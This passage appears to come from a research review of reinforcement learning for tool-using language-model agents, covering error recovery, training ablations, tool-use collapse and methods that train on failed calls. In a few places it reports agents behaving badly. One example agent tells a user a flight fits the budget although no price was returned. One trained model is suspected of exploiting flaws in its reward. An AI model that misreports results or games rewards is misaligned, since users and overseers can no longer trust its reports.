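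The team's analysis of probabilities offers some support for this account. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they measured how improbable each action was under the base model, using the negative logarithm of its probability. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's, and the two sets of values overlapped substantially. The difference was much larger over whole rollouts. The logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained and base models reached about 228 for the trained model's successful rollouts and was about 26 for the base model's. Training had therefore made the base model's successful rollouts more probable too, as one would expect if it amplified what already worked.

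However, the figures for single actions exclude the model's reasoning, while those for whole rollouts include it. Some of the large ratio could therefore reflect new wording in the reasoning that has no effect on success. The team matched rollouts by length, but this does not rule out that possibility.

The evidence favours the view that training makes an API-calling agent's existing habits more reliable, rather than creating them from nothing. Before training, the Apple agent's base model already made three lookups per rollout, and the BFCL base model already repaired more than a quarter of failed calls.

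### Why recovery improved in some studies and barely changed in others

Training substantially improved recovery from errors in the matched tests, but recovery barely changed in Du and colleagues' software-repair agent and remained the weakest ability of the office agent in *OpenForgeRL*. The studies differ in several ways.

| Test | Source of errors | Same errors for both models | What counts as recovery | Before → after |
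|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | The models' own | Yes | Next action corrects the call | 27.2% → 41.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | Injected | Yes | Task completed | 22.9% → 38.5% |
| FrozenLake | Injected | Yes | Task completed | 38.6% → 51.3% |
| AppWorld | The models' own | No | Failed call succeeds later | 77% → 92% |
| Software repair | The models' own | No | Task completed | 63.9% → 66.8% |

Large gains in error repair can produce small gains in completed tasks, because fixing one error may not be enough to finish the task. In the desktop and web rollouts that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. If a task required an agent to correct three failed calls, each on the next action, the improvement on BFCL from 27.2% to 41.4% would raise the chance of correcting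 all three only from 2% to 7%.

A test of the next action can also miss slower recoveries. Duan and colleagues found that agents usually noticed an error within about a step, but the time they took to fix it varied widely. On web tasks, half of recoveries took more than two steps, and one recovery on a desktop task took 78. Training could improve quick corrections without helping much with slow ones.

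But the choice of measure cannot explain everything, because the DeepCoder-MT and FrozenLake tests also required the agent to complete the task, and the gains there were 15.6 and 12.7 points.

Those tests used injected mistakes, which may be easier to repair than a model's own. An agent can correct a random wrong move because no misunderstanding caused it, but an agent that calls the wrong function because it has misread the task will probably misread it again on the next turn. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found such a difference in reasoning problems. Models that they fine-tuned to correct artificial errors were much worse at correcting their own, and often repeated a mistake they had just identified.

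*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else. The injected mistakes in the matched tests appeared in the agent's own history, so they were not necessarily easier to correct than errors the agent had made itself. The BFCL test, which used the models' own errors, still showed a clear improvement, so injection may enlarge the measured effect but does not create all of it.

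Training can also produce large gains in recovery from natural mistakes when the measurement runs to the end of the rollout. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed 72 serious mistakes in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, eight times for each model. The base model, Qwen3-8B, recovered in 8.3% of replays, and the trained model in 72.7%. However, this method trains the model on guidance from a teacher model instead of an outcome reward, so the result shows that such mistakes are often recoverable but doesn't show that an outcome reward would teach an agent to recover from them.

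The strength of the starting model is another possible reason. The software-repair model had 35 billion parameters and already solved almost two-thirds of the rollouts that contained a failed command. The office agent had first imitated a stronger model, whose examples may have included recoveries. The matched tests on DeepCoder-MT and FrozenLake used a model with 4 billion parameters, which had more to learn. Duan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors on a shared set of tasks, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This fits the idea that stronger models start out better at recovering from errors, but none of these studies tested this explanation by giving models of different strengths the same training and the same errors.

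The software-repair comparison did not hold the situation constant, so the trained agent's longer rollouts could hide a larger improvement in recovering from each error. Researchers could test this by replaying the same failed commands with the models from before and after training, and recording whether each model repaired the command and whether it then fixed the bug.

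## How the training setup decides whether tool habits form, last or vanish

Comparing a trained model with its base model can show what changed, but not which part of the training caused the change. To find the cause, researchers run ablations, in which they repeat the training with one part altered. In most ablations of agent training, they measure only how many tasks the agent completes. In a few, they also count tool calls, and in some of those the agent stopped using its tools while its reward went up.

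### AppWorld scores with and without training

Pu and colleagues published detailed AppWorld ablations for their training method, CANOPY. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks with the all-or-nothing reward. In each step, the model attempted every task 32 times, and they updated it once on all 2,880 rollouts. Training took 90 steps, or about 259,000 rollouts.

The table sets the result beside other scores they collected, from AppWorld's leaderboard in August 2026 and from published papers.

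| Agent | Model | Trained for AppWorld | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCL-GP | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| ASSAY | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 89.3% | – |
| CANOPY | Qwen3-14B | Yes | 86.9% | 67.6% |
| Plain agent loop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 83.9% | – |
| ESAT | Qwen3-14B | Yes | 75.2% | 58.5% |
| LOOP | Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 72.6% | 47.2% |

HCL-GP's scores are not comparable with the others because it works on a scenario's three tasks together and debugs its solutions during the test. ASSAY adds written skills to the prompt and hides those that do not help with the current task.

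CANOPY solved five more of the 168 Test-Normal tasks than the plain loop with Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 scored 85.3% in *AppWorld-UL*, and its difference from CANOPY could also be chance. Reinforcement learning therefore brought a small open model to about the level these commercial models reached without training for AppWorld.

ESAT started from the same model as CANOPY but trained it only by imitation, on a stronger model's rollouts with simulated API responses, and scored 75.2%. Imitating AppWorld's flawless solution programs had cut the Apple model's score to 6.2%. ESAT's result suggests that the choice of examples caused that drop, rather than imitation itself.

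### Six altered training runs

CANOPY's 86.9% comes from a single pass through the test with 100 turns per task. With the 50 turns used in training, the same model averaged 79.5% over four passes, which is the baseline for the ablations. Each row below is a separate model that Pu and colleagues trained from scratch. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a value near zero means the model almost always writes the same thing in the same situation.

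| Change to the training | Test-Normal | Points lost | Entropy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | 1.8 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% | 5.4 | 0.140 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | 6.0 | 0.093 |
| No penalty for moving away from the base model | 72.5% | 7.0 | 0.038 |
| Groups of 8 rollouts instead of 32 | 63.1% | 16.4 | 0.156 |
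| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% | 17.4 | 0.036 |

All seven models did well on their training tasks, with average rewards between 0.93 and 1.00 by the end. They differed mostly in how well they handled tasks they had not practised.

Each row comes from a single training run. Pu and colleagues estimate that randomness in the test attempts adds an error of about half a point, but this does not cover variation between training runs. In the Apple study, LOOP's main score was almost five points above its average over three training runs. If CANOPY varies as much, the losses of five to seven points could be partly chance, and the 1.8-point loss from partial credit is weak evidence of a real effect. The two largest losses are much harder to explain by chance.

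But neither of those two has a single clear cause. With groups of 8, the model also trained on a quarter as many rollouts, so some of the 16.4 points may reflect the smaller number of rollouts rather than a shortage of groups with both successes and failures. Training with groups of 8 for four times as many steps would help separate these two explanations.

For the run with two updates, the researchers split each batch in half and updated the model on one half, then the other, so the second half had been generated by a slightly outdated version of the model. But this change also doubled the number of updates and made each one noisier, because it averaged over fewer rollouts. LOOP makes several updates per batch and still raised its model's score by 32 points, so reusing a batch doesn't always ruin training.

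Weighting all tokens equally helped on AppWorld but turned the credit for tool calls negative in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*. This difference fits the earlier argument that equal weighting helps when long rollouts mostly succeed. Average reward in the AppWorld run passed 0.99, so long rollouts must usually have succeeded by then, while only about a quarter of rollouts were correct in the later part of the mathematics run.

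### The dispute over hard tasks

Chen and colleagues left AppWorld's hardest level out of training. Pu and colleagues report that Chen's group did so because it had found those tasks harmful to training. In CANOPY, however, removing those tasks lowered the score by six points.

Pu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to signal coverage. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, only 26% of LOOP's groups of 6 attempts would contain both a success and a failure, compared with 81% of groups of 32.

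Their training logs fit this account. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps, and then more and more groups contained only successes. The hardest tasks kept producing mixed results long after the easier ones had stopped. Large groups help at this stage too. If the model solves a task 99% of the time, a group of 32 attempts has a 28% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 8% for a group of 8.

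But coverage cannot fully explain Chen and colleagues' result, because their partial-credit reward could produce a signal even when all six attempts failed. That signal may have been misleading if the attempts that passed more tests were no closer to a correct approach. In CANOPY, though, partial credit did little harm even with the hardest tasks included, so any harm it did in Chen and colleagues' study would have to depend on the small groups or on another difference between the studies.

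The ablations leave out the combination that would settle the matter:

| | Hardest tasks included | Hardest tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 32 | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1% | Not tested |

If hard tasks are harmful only when groups are small, a model trained with groups of 8 and no hard tasks should score above 63.1%. The hardest level seems to account for 18 of the 90 training tasks, since Chen and colleagues kept 72. Losing a fifth of the tasks might lower the score whatever their difficulty, so a second control would remove the same number of easy tasks instead.

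### Policy drift and the KL anchor

An agent that practises the same 90 tasks for 90 steps can become very good at a few ways of solving them and lose the others. Pu and colleagues call this kind of change policy drift. To limit it, they add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty, or KL anchor, grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the base model. For each token the agent wrote, training minimises:

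−*S* + β × *D*

Here *S* is the reward term, which rises as tokens with a positive advantage become more likely; *D* is the estimated divergence from the base model; and β is 0.0001.

The models trained with and without the anchor learned almost identically for the first half of training, so a study that stopped at step 45 would have found no benefit from the anchor. After about step 70, the unanchored model's entropy collapsed and its score on the development tasks levelled off at 81.6%, while the anchored model kept improving to 87.3%.

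The penalty for drifting from the base model made a difference late in training, when most groups consisted of 32 successful attempts. The advantages in such a group are all zero, so only the penalty still affects the update. In a group with mixed results, the penalty is tiny by comparison. Every rollout has an advantage of at least 0.18 in size, while the penalty's pull on a token that has become more probable than it was in the base model is at most 0.0001, or about 1,800 times weaker.

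Loss of variety may not fully explain why the unanchored model did worse. Its training had also become unstable. By the last step, its gradient, which sets the direction and size of an update, had a magnitude of about 47,000, compared with less than 0.1 in every other run. The model trained with two updates per batch had almost the same entropy as the unanchored one but scored ten points lower, so entropy does not determine the score.

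An anchor to the base model should help preserve documentation lookups if that model often makes them, as it did in the Apple study, but it favours guessing if the model usually guesses.

### Failures that were not the agent's fault

The software that runs the environment can matter as much as the learning rule. Before Pu and colleagues stabilised their AppWorld server, similar training runs levelled off at about 47% completion because errors silently corrupted the environment. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73% to 74%, a gain larger than any drop in their ablations.

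If the server crashes during a careful rollout and the scoring program records a failure, the update discourages everything the agent did, including its lookups. Before computing advantages, CANOPY therefore drops rollouts that end in an error the server reports as its own. If the agent causes the failure, for instance by writing an infinite loop, the rollout still scores zero. The researchers did not record how many rollouts they dropped, so the effect of this rule alone is unknown.

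They also did not count documentation lookups, failed calls or abandoned calls in any of the ablations. A model that lost 17 points may have stopped reading documentation, or it may have read as much as before and reasoned badly about it. They mention that rollouts became shorter during training, but this could come from fewer errors or from fewer lookups. Counting calls to `show_api_doc` in saved rollouts would show whether lookups fell, without any new training.

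### Learning to answer without tools

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* did count tool calls. It compared an existing method, ReTool, with its own method, TACA (transition-aware credit assignment), for training Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python code. Both methods rewarded correct final answers. The table covers the first 100 training steps, except for the last row.

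| | ReTool | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| Rollouts that ran code | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Success rate when the model ran code | 28% | 55% |
| Success rate when it did not | 49% | 25% |
| Average accuracy on six benchmarks after training | 28.6% | 33.2% |

The two runs had similar training accuracy, but the ReTool model had almost stopped running code and made no calls in 73 of the 100 steps. Its benchmark accuracy was close to the 28.3% of a model trained without tools.

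The prompt for these experiments included an instruction to run code at least once before answering, and AppWorld prompts include a similar one to read a function's documentation before calling it. Such an instruction can introduce a habit, but the habit can still disappear if rollouts without it earn more reward.

Credit assignment can remove a tool habit even when the tool works. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four run code, and one of these succeeds. The other four answer directly, and two succeed. The average reward is 0.375, so the attempts with code get an average advantage of −0.125 and the direct ones +0.125. Even if the calls in the three failed code attempts ran perfectly and the model misread the results, the update makes those calls less probable.

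The problem can then reinforce itself, because as calls become rarer, the model gets less practice at using their results while its direct answers keep improving. In the table, each model succeeded more often with the approach it had come to prefer. The models chose when to run code, so the problems in the two groups may differ, but the pattern matches the formula from Hu and colleagues, in which a tool habit grows only if rollouts with the tool do better than those without it. The ReTool model's rollouts with code probably did worse at the start. Before any training, prompting Qwen2.5-1.5B to use code lowered its average benchmark accuracy from 21.0% to 5.5%.

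The study found negative credit for tool calls in a different run, which used a 3-billion-parameter model and another training method. That model kept using its tool, but the share of its calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%. Credit assignment is therefore a plausible reason for ReTool's loss of tool use, but the study does not demonstrate it.

TACA changes the credit for tool calls in three ways:

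- If the tool-call tokens in a group have a negative average advantage, it raises all of them equally until the average is zero.
- It compares the average reward of attempts with and without the tool on the same problem, then adjusts the tokens that begin a call or a final answer in favour of the better option.
- It stores tool calls from successful rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them.

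Removing any one of these lowered average accuracy by about three points. The study does not report tool use for the reduced versions, so we cannot tell which change kept the agent using tools. The first and third also support tool calls whether or not the calls improve the answer, so an agent trained this way might keep making calls that a plain outcome reward would rightly remove.

### Tasks that can be solved without the tool

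Another way to preserve a tool habit is to change the tasks so that they require the tool. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model received still frames from the whole video and could call a tool to examine shorter segments. With ordinary GRPO, tool calls fell to almost zero within seven training steps. The researchers think this happened because the still frames were often enough to answer the question, so a rollout gained nothing from calling the tool.

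Randomly varying the number of frames, together with measures to keep the model's output in a readable format, preserved tool use. With few frames, the model sometimes could not answer without the tool, so attempts that used it could earn more reward than attempts that did not.

During the same training, an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, formatted its output almost perfectly but made no tool calls, so the reward had no calls to reinforce.

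In an API environment, anything that lets the agent do without documentation is equivalent to the extra frames. The agent might have function descriptions in its prompt, or practise a small set of functions until it memorises them, as may have happened with the SQL agent in *VERLTOOL* that stopped testing its queries. Regularly changing the functions, or adding unfamiliar ones, should keep lookups worthwhile, but none of these studies tested this with API documentation.

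### The reasoning before each call

How a model first learns a tool habit may also affect whether the habit survives reinforcement learning. In the image-question experiment by Hu and colleagues, the three sets of demonstrations had roughly equal amounts of text, so demonstrations with more calls contained less reasoning before each call.

| Calls per demonstration | Reasoning before each call | Questions with tool use, before → after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
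|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 tokens | 67.7% → 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2–3 | 302 tokens | 58.5% → 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 161 tokens | 50.6% → 5.4% | 66.2% |

The three models ended with similar accuracy but very different tool habits. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples that explain why a call is useful, and that one trained on calls with little explanation calls tools at the wrong time or misuses the results. Reinforcement learning then removes the habit because it does not increase reward. In the two models whose tool use declined, the calls that remained after training came with more reasoning than the calls made at the start.

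To test this idea, they took the demonstrations with four or more calls, kept only those with the most reasoning per call, and repeated them to keep the total amount of training text about the same. Accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths reached 68.4%, so that mix accounted for much of the gain. In a more direct test, they deleted part of the reasoning before each call but left the calls unchanged, and accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%.

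The filtered demonstrations also made the tools more useful. Access to the tools had lowered the original model's accuracy by 2.7 points, but it raised the filtered model's accuracy by 1.2 points. According to a language model that judged samples of the rollouts, the filtered model interpreted code output correctly 71% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 42% for the original.

However, the filtered model did not consistently use tools more often. On a benchmark of questions about charts, its rate of tool use fell from 2.2% to 0.6%. The experiments therefore support the claim that reasoning before a call improves how a model uses the tool. It remains a hypothesis that this reasoning also determines whether a model keeps using tools, because the only evidence is a comparison of three datasets that also differed in the number of calls.

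If the same holds for API agents, demonstrations should include both the documentation lookup and the reason for it, such as not knowing which login a function requires.

### When tool calls fall apart

A model can also lose the ability to write a valid call. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* describes this in two small models trained on 300 tasks from BFCL. To call a function, these models write a special opening token, the function's name and arguments, and a special closing token. Another special token ends the turn. The harness uses these control tokens to tell a call from an ordinary reply.

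Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Then the token that opens a call began to appear in the middle of replies, and calls lost their closing token. Eventually the control tokens had become far too probable, and the model mostly wrote the opening token followed immediately by the token that ends the turn.

The study does not establish what starts this process. Control tokens appear in almost every attempt, successful or not, so the updates to them should roughly cancel out, but chance imbalances between attempts may be enough to start the process in a small model. The model's failure to recover is easier to explain, because once every attempt fails, the reward no longer indicates which behavior to reinforce.

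Results on a second benchmark, ACEBench, showed that the model had not forgotten how to use tools. The study tested the model on this benchmark, which contains unfamiliar functions, in both the call format used in training and a different one. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | BFCL | ACEBench, same format | ACEBench, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
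| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Alternating, with correct solutions | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Alternating, with correct solutions and written reflections | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

After reinforcement learning alone, the model failed completely in the format it had trained on but did almost as well in the other format as the untrained model. The collapse affected a particular set of tokens and left the underlying skill mostly intact.

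The remedy that worked best was to alternate between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. When every attempt at a task failed, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct solution. This gives the model something to learn from when the reward provides no signal, and repeatedly shows it what a complete call looks like. In one version, they also trained the model on comments that another language model wrote about the first model's attempts.

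Fine-tuning once, before reinforcement learning, was less reliable. It prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only delayed it in Qwen3-1.7B, whose score ended at zero. With alternating training, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 12.5 to as high as 23.25.

However, models trained with alternating training did worse on ACEBench than the untrained model in both formats, and much worse in the unfamiliar one. An agent trained this way may work well in the harness it was trained in but fail when a developer moves it to another.

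CANOPY's larger model may not be the only reason it avoided collapse without fine-tuning. It also used a different benchmark and only one update per batch.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

In the CANOPY ablations, low entropy usually accompanied low scores, but Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that an agent can also go wrong while its output stays varied. They trained small models on puzzles, mathematics, web search, online shopping and programming. The models' reasoning drifted towards general-purpose text that would have suited almost any task, which they call template collapse.

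They divide the variety in a model's reasoning into two parts:

*H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)

*X* is the task and everything the agent has seen so far, and *Z* is its reasoning. *H*(*Z* | *X*) is how much the reasoning varies when the model faces the same situation repeatedly. *I*(*X*; *Z*), the mutual information, is how much information the reasoning contains about the situation. If an agent phrased "I should check the details carefully" in a hundred ways on every task, *H*(*Z* | *X*) would be high and *I*(*X*; *Z*) would be close to zero.

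Researchers estimate the mutual information between tasks and reasoning by calculating the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning under each task in the batch. If the true task usually gives the highest probability, the reasoning depends on the task. With 64 tasks, template reasoning that ignored the task would match the right one only 1.6% of the time. This measure began to fall well before the models' scores did. Across training runs, its correlation with task success was +0.39, while entropy's correlations with success were slightly negative.

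Wang and colleagues blame groups whose attempts all earn similar rewards. The rewards in these groups give the model little direction, but penalties such as the KL anchor act with the same strength on every task. To test this, they ranked groups by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter. Task success and mutual information both declined steadily from the quarter with the most variation to the quarter with the least. Dropping low-variation groups from ordinary training raised a PPO-trained model's success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake.

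The evidence for the role of rewards is stronger than the evidence against the penalties. When the researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty, entropy changed but mutual information hardly did. If the penalty were erasing the link between task and reasoning, a weaker penalty should have helped restore it, so the result is compatible with the benefit Pu and colleagues found from a light anchor. It is unknown whether the anchor also kept the agent's reasoning specific to each task in the study by Pu and colleagues, who measured entropy but not mutual information.

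A documentation habit could become a template in the same way. An agent might open the same few pages at the start of every task because successful rollouts happened to begin like that. Counting lookups would not distinguish this agent from one that reads about each unfamiliar function before calling it. Researchers could instead check how often the agent later calls the functions it has read about, and whether it reads different pages for different tasks.

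## Training agents on their own failed calls

Ordinary training exposes an agent to many failures but gives it little chance to compare ways of fixing them. In eight rollouts of the same task, an agent may make eight different mistakes, with only one response to each. Training therefore compares the scores of whole rollouts, not of different responses to the same error. A low score also doesn't show what a better call would have been.

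As training succeeds, an agent makes fewer errors and so gets less practice recovering from them. The Apple agent's error rate per turn, for example, fell by almost two-thirds. The remaining errors may also be the hardest for the agent to fix.

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured errors and repairs separately. They had GPT-5.6 Terra read rollouts by Qwen3-8B on BFCL and τ²-Bench, mark each step that was clearly wrong given what the agent knew, and check whether the agent later repaired it. Before training, 19.5% of steps were wrong, and the agent repaired 18.7% of them. Training with Reinforce++, a method that uses outcome rewards without a critic, reduced the number of errors but left the share repaired about the same.

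In the matched BFCL test, by contrast, ordinary training clearly improved repairs. That test gave both models the same faulty calls, whereas Li and Cai tested each model on its own errors, including mistakes that produced no error message. Their trained model may therefore have improved somewhat despite its flat repair rate, if its remaining errors were harder to fix.

### From one failed call to eight new attempts

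*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent several attempts at repairing the same mistake. Each of the 630 training examples consists of a conversation so far and the correct next call. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, which cover 11 domains such as healthcare and smart homes.

The reward depends partly on how closely the agent's call matches the correct one, and not on the final state of a task. The formula for this match is:

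correctness = ½ × (1 if the function is right, otherwise 0) + ½ × (average overlap between the parameter values)

The reward also covers format and length. Format can contribute more than correctness early in training and less later. To see how the method works, suppose the agent has to send money on Venmo and makes the mistake described earlier, using the parameter `receiver_phone` when the function takes `receiver_email`.

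1. The model attempts the decision eight times, followed by an ordinary GRPO update. If all eight attempts contain the same mistake, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.
2. Every attempt with a correctness below 1 counts as a failure. An error simulator, which is a second language model, reads the conversation, the failed call and the correct call, then writes an error message. Here it might report that `receiver_phone` is not a valid parameter and that the function identifies people by email. (For malformed calls, a program supplies a standard message.)
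3. The training program adds the failed call and the message to the conversation and stores the result. It uses the newest failures first, because older ones may be mistakes the model no longer makes.
4. The model makes eight new attempts from the stored conversation. Suppose that three use the email address and score 1, while five repeat the phone number and share a lower score. GRPO gives the three an advantage of +1.29 and the five −0.77.

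All eight new attempts follow the same error, so the differences between their scores reflect only how the model responded to it.

The error simulator is a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on about 2,000 messages written by Claude Sonnet 4. It is supposed to describe the problem without revealing the answer, and human annotators judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages did so. But one of the paper's examples of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", contains the value the agent needs, which some real APIs include in their error messages but many do not.

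### How much Fission-GRPO adds

The table shows accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks for three sizes of Qwen3. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO designed to remove a bias related to response length.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 19.4% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 17.1% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 16.1% | 34.8% | 44.9% |
| Fission-GRPO, one generic error message | 17.8% | 37.3% | 44.0% |
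| Fission-GRPO, simulated error messages | 20.4% | 40.9% | 46.8% |

Ordinary GRPO raises the largest model's score by 14 points, to 42.75%, and Fission-GRPO adds another four, to reach 46.75%. Fission-GRPO beat GRPO at all three model sizes, so its advantage is probably not due to chance. Its lead over Dr. GRPO at the largest size is less certain, because it is only 1.9 points, or 15 of the 800 tasks.

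The largest model's recovery rate, its success rate in rollouts with at least one error, was on average 5.7 points higher than with GRPO. Its success rate in rollouts without errors was only 1.75 points higher. Better recovery therefore seems to explain most of the gain, although the two models were recovering from different errors.

In the version with a generic message, the agent was told only that its call had failed and that it should check the function name, format and parameters. This version produced between a fifth and a third of the full method's gain over GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from specific feedback, written by a simulator that was given the correct call. Extra training does not explain the gain, because Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% and GRPO 41.75% when Zhang and colleagues gave both methods 432 updates.

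One example of the change in behaviour is a BFCL task in which the agent moves `log.txt` into an archive folder and then has to search the file for a keyword. The GRPO-trained model looked for the file in its old location, guessed a path that also failed, and then invented a parameter for the command that lists files. The Fission-trained model got the same initial error, but it used `find` to locate the file, moved to the right folder and completed the search.

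It is unclear how training taught the model to look for the file first. The reward compares each attempt with a single correct call, so if that call were the search, a lookup would score poorly. Some training examples may have had a lookup as the correct call, or the model may have learned more generally to use the information in error messages. Rewarding any sequence of calls that gets the task working again would encourage such lookups more directly.

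Li and Cai also trained models with Fission-GRPO, using their own data, and got mixed results. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.4% on BFCL, compared with 42.8% for GRPO and 41.8% for the untrained model. But their 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%, slightly below the untrained model and 1.6 points below GRPO. On τ²-Bench, both models did worse than before training.

### Hints that the agent later has to do without

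ReflectPO, Li and Cai's method, has the agent resume a real rollout from a point where it was going wrong. The training program saves the state of the environment after every action. To find promising points to resume from, it compares rollouts that began identically but diverged and earned different rewards, and it looks for places where an agent repeated itself.

At each point, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a hint. The program restores the saved state, adds the hint to the environment's last response, and lets the agent continue to the end of the task. If the original rollout scored *r* and the new one scores *r*′, every action after the hint gets the advantage:

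(*r*′ − *r*) / σ, limited to between −1 and +1

Here σ is the standard deviation of advantages at branching points in the batch. Before the update, the program removes the hint from the text, so the model learns to make the successful repair without a hint.

In one training task, an agent had to replace a pharmacy order. It searched the catalogue for Metaprox with the dosage "850mg tablet" and for Loratadine with "10mg tablet". Both searches returned an empty list and no error message. The hint was to search by name and inspect how the catalogue recorded dosages. The agent then searched with "850mg" and "10mg" and found the medicines, since the catalogue stored "tablet" in a separate field. Although the agent had corrected its wrong guess, the score rose only from 0.36 to 0.39 because most of the task remained unfinished.

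With Qwen3-8B, ReflectPO raised the average score across BFCL and τ²-Bench to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for Reinforce++ and 39.6% before training. About half of its lead over Reinforce++ came from a more detailed way of assigning credit to actions in ordinary rollouts. This change alone brought the score to 43.2%, and adding the hinted rollouts raised it to 45.4%.

The trained agent's error repair rate was 2.5 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++. If Reinforce++ left the original rate of 18.7% almost unchanged, the trained agent still failed to repair about four in five errors.

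Li and Cai's example of a successful recovery also contains a failure. The agent had to set a travel budget equivalent to 20,000 renminbi, but it requested the currency conversion in the same turn as it set the budget, so it entered $20,000 before seeing the result. On the next turn it corrected the limit to $2,857.14. Later in the conversation, it booked a flight that was supposed to cost no more than $2,500. The booking response contained no price, yet the agent told the user that the cost was within the limit.

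### Writing new tasks around old mistakes

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to choose what the agent practises next. After every 12 batches of rollouts, a language model reads a sample of failures and successes and describes recurring mistakes. The system then generates up to ten new tasks that test those weaknesses. For example, if the agent often picks the wrong version of a product, a new task might have a customer ask to exchange one of several items that differ only in size or colour.

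To make sure each task is solvable, the system first finds a sequence of calls that works in the environment, then writes a customer request that requires it. The reward depends mainly on whether the agent leaves the database in the right state and gives the customer the right information. The agent is also penalized for repeated calls, malformed calls and changing data without first verifying the customer's identity.

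Wang and colleagues tested the method on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column shows the estimated probability that the agent would succeed in all three attempts.

| Training | One attempt | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 43.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 69.0% | 47.4% |
| SENTINEL | 74.9% | 51.2% |

Training on general tasks lowered a fine-tuned model's score from 74.3% to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. The researchers suggest that the model trained on general tasks may have started repeating calls or exploiting flaws in the reward.

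Diagnosing the failures may not have caused the difference in results, because SENTINEL also kept adding new tasks during training, whereas the general tasks were fixed in advance. A run that added as many new tasks without using the diagnosis would test whether the diagnosis mattered.

The mistakes SENTINEL found mostly involved choosing the wrong item, confusing two orders, or leaving out a required step. An API may accept all of these without returning an error. SENTINEL therefore mainly teaches an agent to avoid mistakes that the API doesn't flag, and the study did not measure recovery after an error. The same approach could still help teach agents to look up documentation. If an agent often guessed parameter names, the system could generate tasks in which the obvious name was wrong.

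### Learning from repeated calls without a task reward

Repeating a failed call unchanged is a mistake that a program can detect without knowing the right answer. *DeLoop*, a Google study by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), defines a loop as a call with the same arguments and result as an earlier call in the rollout. This includes successful calls that return nothing new.

The experiments mainly used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling functions. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when given its full history. When the harness summarised older turns to save space, the figure rose to 57.3%.

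In one task, the agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same location each time because it had not marked that server as visited. Eventually it called `MarkVisited`. DeLoop turns this into a preference pair in which both actions follow the history that led to the repeated search. The repeated search is the rejected action, and `MarkVisited` is the preferred one.

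The model then trains on 8,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises:

−log σ(β × [log(*p*⁺/*p*₀⁺) − log(*p*⁻/*p*₀⁻)])

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions under the model being trained, *p*₀⁺ and *p*₀⁻ are their probabilities under the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.05. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred action over the rejected one.

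Unlike the outcome rewards discussed so far, this signal does not depend on whether the agent completed the task, and 82.6% of the pairs came from failed rollouts. DeLoop therefore shows what an agent can learn from its own history, but does not show the effect of training on an environment's reward.

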